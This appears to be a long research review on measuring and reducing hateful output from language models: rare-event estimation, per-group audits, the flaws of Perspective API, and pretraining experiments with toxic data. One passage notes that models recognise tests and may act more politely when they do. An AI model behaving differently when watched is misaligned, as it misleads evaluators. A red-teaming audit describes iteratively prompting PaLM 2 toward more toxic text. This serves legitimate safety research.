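About one in 2,600 of GPT-5.4's replies is hateful. At that rate, a test of 3,000 ordinary conversations would have a 31% chance of finding none. The figure for GPT-5 is based on roughly 23 replies in 200,000, so luck alone could have changed it by several points.

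Grading errors, like filtering errors, matter more the rarer the target is. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless reply in 5,000 as hateful would report 20 cases per 100,000, half of GPT-5.4's figure, for a model that never produced any. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, though Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. The sample also leaves out business customers, software that uses the models directly, and chats that users had marked as temporary, which people who want a chatbot to write abuse may well prefer.

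To predict these rates before a model's release, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This correctly predicted whether the rate of hateful replies would rise or fall in all three releases they examined. The size of the change was harder to predict. They forecast 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 but later measured 39.0.

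OpenAI also keeps a collection of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the ones about hate, almost 150 times the rate in real conversations. Difficult prompts are an efficient way to find failures, but failure rates on them are a poor guide to how often users will encounter failures. Models can also often recognise conventional tests. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from a set of such tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. That set covered deception, cheating and technical skill, not toxicity, but a model that recognises a toxicity test might be more polite than usual.

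### Estimating rates too low to sample

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate the chance of an output too rare to find by random sampling, given a model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive.

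One solution is importance sampling, which over-samples the inputs most likely to produce toxic output and then weights each result by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this. Here p(x) is the probability of input x in normal use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is a hateful rant, and that a model responds abusively to half of these rants and is never abusive otherwise. The true rate of abuse is one in 20,000, so a test of 1,000 randomly sampled prompts would probably produce no abusive replies. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 prompts rants, about 250 replies will be abusive. To correct for the extra rants, the tester counts each abusive reply as only 0.0002 of a reply, which is the rants' normal share of prompts divided by their share in the test (0.0001/0.5). The estimated rate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 20,000, which matches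 the true rate.

The correction works only if the tester knows which kinds of prompts lead to toxic output. If the model also insults a small group in reply to questions about recipes, and the test includes almost no such questions, the estimate will most likely be too low.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that estimates how often a rare output occurs without finding any input that causes it. The method records activations, the internal numbers the model computes on the way to an output, for ordinary inputs. It then splits each input's activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives more than four billion artificial combinations, some of which may lead to the rare output although none of the real inputs did. The estimate is correct only if the two parts vary independently.

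They tested both methods on models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the rare events were single tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find these probabilities, they had to run each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. Importance sampling was usually the more accurate method, and both were better than random sampling.

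*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both methods on the same problem. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that triggered them and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high, because the parts were not independent.

Parulekar and Liu's own method replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. It measures how often the activations come a little closer to producing the target, then how often those that did come closer still, and so on. Nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a combined probability of one in a billion. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third.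 When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for rare abuse might reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

Larger models are also harder to measure because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small chat models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email. When only the most likely answer to each request was counted, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% and Qwen with 63.9%. Olmo 3 7B's rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

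Part of that increase could come from the classifier that judged the answers. If it marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer in 10,000 attempts, even if the model refused every time. It can't have been that inaccurate on Olmo's answers, because it flagged none of them for 82% of the requests. It may have made more mistakes with models whose refusals were less clear.

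Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how probable it was in the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

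A tester can also prove a minimum rate. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer, so a tester can search for harmful answers to a given prompt and add up their probabilities, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. If the total is one in 50,000, the true rate can't be lower, even if the search was haphazard. The proof assumes the classifier labels each answer correctly, and it gives no upper limit because the search may have missed far more than it found.

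In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and examine how the highest p grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests that −ln p for the riskiest prompt should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

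Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability, p, of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the probability will be 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. In tests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on only the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so one unusual prompt can distort them. They also rely on users sending the same sort of prompts as the testers did.

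Most of these methods need activations or exact word probabilities, which companies rarely disclose for their best models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method that needs only the model's replies. They generate artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary and, like Parulekar and Liu, approach the rare event in steps. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. They warn that these probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to real use.

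Researchers have tried these techniques mainly on dangerous instructions, false statements and runaway answers. Applying them to hatred of small groups would require a suitable set of prompts, because a test can't detect insults against a group it never mentions.

### Groups that an average hides

A model's overall rate of toxic replies can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a model is insulting in 1% of its replies about most groups but in 20% of its replies about one small group, and that one prompt in 10,000 mentions this group. Replies about the group would raise the overall rate only from 1% to 1.002%. In a random sample of 100,000 prompts, about ten would mention the group, and about two of those would get insulting replies.

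Testing each group equally often makes the problem more visible in the average, but only if there are few groups. If one group has a toxic output rate of 20% and the others have a rate of 1%, the average is 2.5% with 13 groups but 1.02% with 1,266. With that many groups, the tester has to report each group's result separately.

The number 13 comes from *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups. A language model generated the sentences, some with a method that favoured hateful sentences a toxicity classifier failed to recognise. The dataset focuses on implicit hate, such as a calm claim that a group is poor because it doesn't value education. Each group has similar numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, so a classifier can't do well just by treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity. People who read a selection of the sentences thought humans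 had written 90.5% of the machine-written ones.

ToxiGen was built to train and test classifiers, but researchers also use its prompts to test what models write. Surana and colleagues gave the prompts to a version of GPT-2 that they had steered away from toxic language. They counted 98.5% of the continuations as safe, meaning that these scored below 0.5 on Perspective API. The true share of safe continuations is probably lower, because Perspective API often misses implicit hate, which these prompts invite.

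Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024), in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, covered far more groups: 193 nationalities, 1,023 ethnic groups and 50 religions. They gave Google's PaLM 2 a sentence saying that a group "are nice people" or "are not nice people" and told it to make the sentence more toxic. They then fed each result back with the same instruction until PaLM 2's safety filter blocked the exchange or the text repeated itself. They did this 60 times for each group, varying the randomness of the output and keeping the filter at its weakest setting. About 93% of the 75,960 runs produced at least one toxic text.

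PaLM 2 blocked the first request in 23.8% of the runs about religions, 10.75% of those about nationalities and 5.41% of those about ethnic groups, many of which are minorities. Its developers may have focused mainly on the groups that people argue about most, or the filter may not have recognised the names of many small ethnic groups. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a safety test limited to well-known groups would have made the filter look better than it was.

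The audit measures whether a model follows a direct instruction to write hateful text, not whether it produces such text unprompted. It also provides little evidence about any single group, because 60 runs that differ only in their settings are a small and repetitive sample. The attacks often shifted to other targets, including women and LGBTQ+ people, who were not among the starting groups. PaLM 2 is now old, and Google strengthened its safeguards after learning of the results. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the method even at the time.

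Testing 1,266 groups thoroughly would take about 1.9 million replies, because measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 replies per group. With only 100 replies per group, about four groups would show a rate of 5% or more by chance even if the true rate were 1% for every group, so an auditor who published only the worst results would be reporting random variation.

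Newer tests do not necessarily cover more groups. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests that runs on an ordinary laptop. Its bias test takes three categories from an older benchmark and adds age and nationality. Five broad categories may be all that a laptop can handle, but a developer using them cannot notice a problem affecting, for instance, Roma or Yazidis.

### Faults in the standard scoring tool

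The results so far all depend on a tool that can tell toxic text from harmless text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discussions. Another 83 used it mainly as a baseline for other classifiers, and 18 critiqued it. It was a reasonable choice because it was free, fast and comparatively well documented, and it covered 18 languages. Once it was part of the main benchmarks, new papers also needed it to compare their results with older ones.

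Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective API was never fit for measuring toxic output. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be rude or unreasonable and must also be likely to drive people away. The instructions for the people who labelled its training data treated either condition as enough, so the tool learned a broader concept than the one researchers were citing. It also read only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This hardly matters for the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but a chatbot's answer can easily be longer, and an insult after the cutoff would not have affected its score.

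Hartmann and colleagues also object to reading the scores as probabilities, because Jigsaw had adjusted them on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in real text. In such a dataset, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 2% of a model's replies are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for a reply with that score are 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. This calculation assumes that the model's replies otherwise resemble the comments in the dataset, which they may not, but it shows how a seemingly strict cut-off could still produce mostly false alarms.

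Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective API's toxicity ratings with their own and found the tool less reliable on machine-written text. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but on 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation between the two sets of ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined how this affected published results. Hartmann and colleagues recount that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, although the text had not changed. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in a well-known toxicity ranking. A model tested in 2023 could therefore look less toxic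 than one tested in 2020 solely because of the test date.

Perspective API scores are not comparable between languages either. The tool gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, model output containing the Hindi word could be counted as non-toxic. One word doesn't establish how accurately the tool scores Hindi in general. The tool can also score text too high, as when it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

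Some errors came from researchers using Jigsaw's tool for tasks it was not designed for, such as detecting political incivility. In a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33. Papers that use the tool's general toxicity score to measure hate speech risk similar errors.

Hartmann and colleagues, who criticize Perspective API, note that outsiders know so much about its faults because Jigsaw published its documentation, training data and bias tests. Outsiders cannot examine its closed competitors in the same way, so the long list of faults does not show that Perspective API was worse than they are. In tests on real online posts, it detected hate speech poorly but still did better than classifiers from universities.

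Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements from January 2027, because Perspective API is closing. Its closure notice cites lower demand for such tools as a reason and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective API on the same texts, but not to score a new language model, because the model's continuations won't be among the scored texts.

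### When one tool filters and grades

A toxicity detection tool's errors are harder to notice when developers use it both to filter a corpus and to grade the model trained on it. If the tool misses a kind of hate speech, that speech stays in the corpus, the model learns it, and the tool misses it again in the model's output. If the tool wrongly flags harmless text about a group, as many classifiers do when text contains identity words, filtering removes that text from the corpus. The model then writes less of it, so the tool flags less of the model's output and the model's score improves.

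The following invented figures describe 1,000 continuations by a model trained on unfiltered text and 1,000 by a model trained on filtered text.

| Kind of continuation | Unfiltered corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate, which the tool flags | 40 | 5 |
| Implicit hate, which the tool misses | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless text about gay people, which the tool wrongly flags | 40 | 5 |
| Toxic according to the tool | 80 | 10 |
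| Actually toxic | 60 | 25 |

The tool measured an 88% reduction in toxicity after filtering, but the real reduction is 58%. The model has also almost stopped writing harmless text about gay people, and the tool scores this loss as a reduction in toxicity.

Training a model on the tool's definition of toxicity can have a similar effect. Surana and colleagues steered GPT-2 using two other copies of it, which other researchers had trained further on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, one on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. Jigsaw's classifier rated 100% of the resulting continuations of RealToxicityPrompts as safe. The steering probably made GPT-2 less abusive, but the perfect score is weak evidence of how much, because the classifier and the training data share the same standards.

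Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on how published studies used the tool. They acknowledge that this evidence is qualitative, and they have not measured how large the distortion is in practice. The circularity casts doubt on the size of an improvement, but there may still be one, as in the invented example, where explicit hate did decline. Scoring the output with a second, unrelated grader could often distinguish a real improvement from an apparent one. The problem matters for experiments in which researchers filter a corpus and retrain a model, because several of them relied on Perspective API.

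### Possible replacements

Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, covers seven languages. Anyone can keep a copy, so researchers can repeat a measurement years later. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits much of Perspective API's definition of toxicity. They warn in the documentation that it treats swearing as toxic regardless of tone and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

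OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories. But researchers who switch to it still depend on a model that the provider can change, because they call it by a name that always refers to the latest version. In three years, they may again find that half of the prompts first rated toxic are now rated harmless.

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let users define in writing what counts as harmful. That suits a contested concept like toxicity, and researchers can store the model files. However, two laboratories that give the same guard model different instructions are in effect using different instruments, and researchers seldom record the instructions as carefully as they would a version number. Surana and colleagues also cite a study in which both models often classified hate expressed through metaphor as harmless. Guard models can also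 over-flag text that mentions some groups, as the audits found filters did with mentions of women.

General language models can also do the grading. Srikantha and colleagues rejected Perspective API because it might change or go offline, and used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the judge instead. Claude Haiku is also a commercial service with the same risks, and it was the only closed model among the four being tested. They report clear differences in toxicity between the open models and the closed one, but a reader can't tell how much is due to better behaviour and how much to the judge favouring its own style. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT have a milder form of the same weakness, since GPT-5 graded both its own replies and those of its successors.

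Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both stable versions and clear documentation of what it measures and where it stops being valid. They recommend open models with fixed versions, published instructions for any language model used as a judge, and human labels wherever possible. They also want future tools to account for who is speaking to whom and to report how much people disagree about a text. Both changes would help with reclaimed slurs, though collecting details about speakers would reduce their privacy.

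People can feasibly check the replies that a classifier has flagged, since at GPT-5.4's rate of hate there would be about 390 in a million. Finding hateful replies that the classifier missed is much harder. If it missed as many as it caught, someone who read 1,000 unflagged replies would have only a 32% chance of finding any. An auditor can improve those odds by reading mostly replies that mention a particular group, or on which several classifiers disagree, and then weighting the results as in importance sampling.

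## Pretraining experiments that remove or add toxic text

The most direct way to learn how toxic text affects a model is to train the model twice, once with the text and once without. Pretraining is expensive, so few teams have done this, and they have used small models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They all found that a base model trained on more toxic text writes more of it. It is less clear whether developers should remove such text, because models also learn to recognise toxicity from it, and in one study it made them easier to detoxify afterwards.

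### What stricter filtering gains and costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on variants of C4 without its blocklist and of the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers and code. They scored each document's toxicity with Perspective API and deleted everything above a cut-off, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. For comparison, they trained one model on C4 without its least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06) and another on C4 with the blocklist applied.

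| Deleted from C4 | Text left | Toxic continuations of prompts about gender, race or religion | Toxic output, three tests | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | 4.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Nothing | 100% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 3.9% | 0 | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 3.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
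| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 2.4% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 1.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 1.2% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a blocklisted word | 79% | 2.3% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |

*The last three columns show the average change relative to the model trained on all of C4.*

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output. Perspective API was used both to choose the documents to delete and to score the results, which could exaggerate the improvement. But filtering with the blocklist, which works independently of Perspective API, also cut toxic output by a quarter. The blocklist deleted 21% of the text, while filtering with Perspective API achieved nearly as large a reduction by deleting 14%.

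Filtering reduced toxic output more than it reduced detection scores. At a cut-off of 0.5, toxic output fell by a third and detection by less than 2%. Most of the larger drop in detection at 0.3 came from two test sets designed to be hard for classifiers, where scores fell by 8% and 10%. Scores on ToxiGen fell by only 1%. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each detection task before testing it, which may have hidden part of the damage. They also had about as many settings as models, so they can have repeated few runs, and differences of less than 1% may be noise.

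Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may have hurt question answering by leaving less text to learn from. It may also have done so by removing unusually good text. Documents with high toxicity scores in C4 were 2.5 times as long as average, and books in the Pile had some of the highest quality scores but also the most toxic content, such as the swearing, sex and violence in novels. When Longpre and colleagues left the books out of the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% and question answering by 2.7%. Leaving out the much smaller collection of chat logs, emails and subtitles made almost no difference to either.

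*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, replacing each deleted document with a clean one to keep the amount of text constant. With filtering, the share of RealToxicityPrompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 36%. Perplexity on harmless text did not rise, but accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 49.1%. A developer with plenty of spare text can therefore probably avoid much of the loss in performance that Longpre and colleagues measured.

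### Learning to recognise toxic text

A developer might want a model to recognise toxic text so that it can moderate a forum or respond sensibly to an abusive user. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested whether this ability requires toxic training text. They started with a checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model, from shortly before the end of its pretraining. The model's corpus had been through a toxicity filter, and they replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion tokens with Reddit documents that the filter had rejected.

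One version of the model trained on the whole documents, and another trained on only their harmless sentences. The first got better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, but it also wrote more toxic text. The second did not improve at recognition, so the gain seems to have come from the toxic sentences themselves and not just from exposure to Reddit. Three runs of each version gave consistent results.

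### Adding 4chan to the corpus

If training on toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also help the model avoid producing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, starting with a toy experiment on how models represent rare concepts.

A language model seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of a feature i as

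entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a flat plane, for example, three features can at best lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. Pushing the activations one unit along one of these lines then also moves them half a unit along the other two. A method that suppresses one concept by pushing against its direction will therefore disturb the concepts that overlap with it.

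The toy model was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with only four dimensions. It learned sequences of four symbols produced by three different rules, which gave it twelve features to represent. The lowest possible average entanglement for twelve features in four dimensions is √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or 0.43, but the model's average was about 0.8. When one of the rules supplied few of the training sequences, its features were more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues added more sequences from that rule, the entanglement of its features fell sharply and approached the average for the other features. This resembles the link Merullo and colleagues found between the frequency of facts and simple internal structure.

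By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction that also represents unrelated concepts. To test this in real language models, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each share. They kept the amount of C4 text the same so that any harm could not come from having less of it.

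The 4chan text had little effect on the models' general ability. On a broad test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% with a 20% share. Recognition of toxicity improved steadily. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the one with none, but more of them were highly accurate.

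They then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering, which means shifting a model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. They steered 30 attention heads at three strengths and used Perspective API to score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Prediction loss, C4 only | Prediction loss, 10% 4chan |
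|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

*Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. Lower is better in every column.*

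Without treatment, the model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model, as in the earlier experiments, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. The advantage peaked at about 10%. With larger shares of 4chan text, steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered C4 model.

Strong steering made the model with 4chan text much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose to 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of 25, compared with 14 before steering. The fairest comparison is between models with similar losses, here the model with 4chan text under medium steering (2.85) and the C4 model under strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the model with 4chan text scored far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues had trained their head classifiers on ToxiGen sentences.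 If the steering directions came from the same classifiers, ToxiGen was the easier test, and the benefit for other kinds of text may be modest.

Results from ordinary post-training don't have this problem. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, only slightly better than the C4 model's 39.3. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced a much larger difference. The model with 4chan text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 38.9 and 29.7 for the C4 model, and their prediction losses were almost equal (2.73 and 2.71). This is the best evidence in the paper that toxic pretraining text can help. But preference training barely changed the C4 model, so a method that worked better on that model might produce a smaller gap.

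Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to a toxicity direction in two of the models. The list for the model with 25% 4chan text included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The list for the C4 model included "Gay". Steering a model away from such a direction could also make it avoid harmless mentions of these groups, just as an over-flagging filter removes them from a corpus, and this loss would show up as an improvement in the toxicity scores.

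### Deleting toxic sentences from a small corpus

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes an experiment in the opposite direction. Its models resemble BERT, which fills in missing words instead of writing continuations, and they train on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. One training run takes about 30 GPU hours, compared with over 500 for BERT. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful.

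The study measured bias much as Yahia and colleagues did, by counting how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype than to its opposite. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Deleting all the toxic sentences reduced this bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language tests.

That loss of ability could have explained the lower bias, since models that are better at language also tend to score as more biased (the correlation is 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across sixteen standard ones). To test this, the study included a control run that deleted an equal number of harmless sentences. Language ability fell by as much as before, but bias fell less, so removing the toxic sentences must account for some of the reduction. The paper presents these results as curves without exact figures. It shows repeat runs for an experiment on gender balance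 but not for this one, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In another run, a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead. This slightly improved language ability but reduced bias surprisingly little. The paper suggests that the rewriting model may have introduced biases of its own. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked for non-toxic sentences with the same meaning, which can leave a stereotype in place in politer words.

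Rewriting toxic text may work better when it also changes the message. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to turn harmful web pages into about 100 billion tokens of text that explains the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They also added examples of refusals and put a marker on harmful passages so that their 1.7-billion-parameter model could learn to avoid what tends to follow the marker. Together, these measures cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The harmful prompts cover fraud, hacking and other harms besides hate. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also reports that rewriting the toxic parts of a dataset substantially lowered the toxicity of models trained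 on it, while mostly preserving the text's meaning.

### Why adding and removing can both help

The results of the 4chan and BabyLM experiments are compatible, although they seem to support opposite policies. The BabyLM models had no post-training or steering, and Li and colleagues also found that more toxic text made such models worse. Their argument for adding toxic text applies only if the developer later detoxifies the model, and someone who releases a base model cannot count on users to do so.

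The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues did not test for stereotypes, which may remain even when steering suppresses a model's insults. The BabyLM study did not test what its models write, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* reports that models trained on the BabyLM corpus produced hate speech in conversations with a "teacher" model, which is one reason the organisers cleaned the corpus.

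Scale may also matter. The toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus probably amount to 3 or 4 million words, while a 10% share of 4chan text comes to about 2 billion tokens. A small model trained on a few million hostile words may learn the associations in them without forming a concept of toxicity distinct enough to steer.

The most important difference for developers is that 4chan was a bulk source. Its posts share a style and a set of topics, so a model can learn to recognise them as one kind of text. The hate that survives filtering is scattered across news comments, blogs and forums that otherwise look ordinary, and a model may not form the same clear concept from it. Li and colleagues deliberately added a large amount of openly hostile text, so their results don't justify leaving scattered hate in a corpus to avoid the inconvenience of filtering.

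They also wrongly treated C4 as almost free of toxic text. If the shares Mendu and colleagues found for C4's pages also hold for its tokens, the "clean" corpus contained about 400 million toxic tokens, including about 60 million of hate and violence. The experiment therefore compared training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, so it can't show how a model trained on none would respond to steering.

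### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Toxic documents usually contain harmless text too. Wang and colleagues used Reddit documents that had all failed Dolma's toxicity filter. In these documents, 46% of the tokens were in sentences that the filter's classifier rated harmless, and 16% were in sentences it rated definitely toxic. Deleting whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and also removes the replies and comments that could teach a model how people respond to abuse.

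Wang and colleagues kept the toxic sentences but changed what the model learned from them. Ordinary pretraining adds −ln p to the loss for a token with probability p. In their simplest method, toxic tokens add nothing to the loss. The model still uses them to predict the harmless tokens that follow, but it is not trained to produce them. A stricter version adds −ln(1 − p) for definitely toxic tokens, a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives them.

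Both methods made the model better at recognizing toxic comments than normal training on the same documents did, without the increase in toxic output that came with normal training. The advantage remained after the models had learned to follow instructions. The model trained with the stricter method was somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than the one trained with the simpler method (perplexity of 17.9 versus 17.1). These experiments changed only the end of one model's pretraining, so they don't show what would happen if a developer used either method from the beginning.

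Coalson and colleagues try to find the tokens that cause toxic output, whether or not they look toxic. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example were given slightly more weight in training. The standard technique worked poorly. Deleting up to 10% of the examples, starting with the most influential, reduced toxicity by at most 10%, partly because the documents ranked most influential were full of ordinary words such as "the".

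Their improved version proceeds in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each token promotes a set of toxic continuations, and subtract how much it promotes harmless ones.
2. Rank the documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high the scores are.
3. Go down the ranking and select the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.
4. Train a new model that is penalised for predicting the selected tokens.

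The results for a 1-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Training text | Prompts with a toxic continuation | The same, scored for implicit toxicity | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Documents with listed words replaced | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Documents flagged by Detoxify replaced | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
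| Selected tokens penalised | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

Penalising 2% of the tokens reduced toxic output far more than replacing documents did. Part of the ninefold reduction may come from the choice of test, because the toxic continuations that guided the selection also came from RealToxicityPrompts, though from different prompts, and Detoxify both chose them and scored the results. When measured with a classifier trained to detect implicit hate, the reduction was about 2.4-fold, which is still more than either filter achieved.

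The penalty reduced fluency more than filtering did, and its formula may help explain why. Each selected token adds ln p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and ln p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by 2.3, but would reduce it by only 0.009 under the stricter rule of Wang and colleagues. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of tokens that the model already almost never produces. Coalson and colleagues expect the drop in fluency to shrink with more training data, but they did not test this in pretraining.

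Coalson and colleagues' claim that their models do not encode toxicity internally goes further than their evidence. When they shifted the final activations of one model in the direction opposite to toxicity, its output became toxic for every prompt. They infer that the model has learned to suppress toxicity, but to do that it must represent toxicity in some sense.

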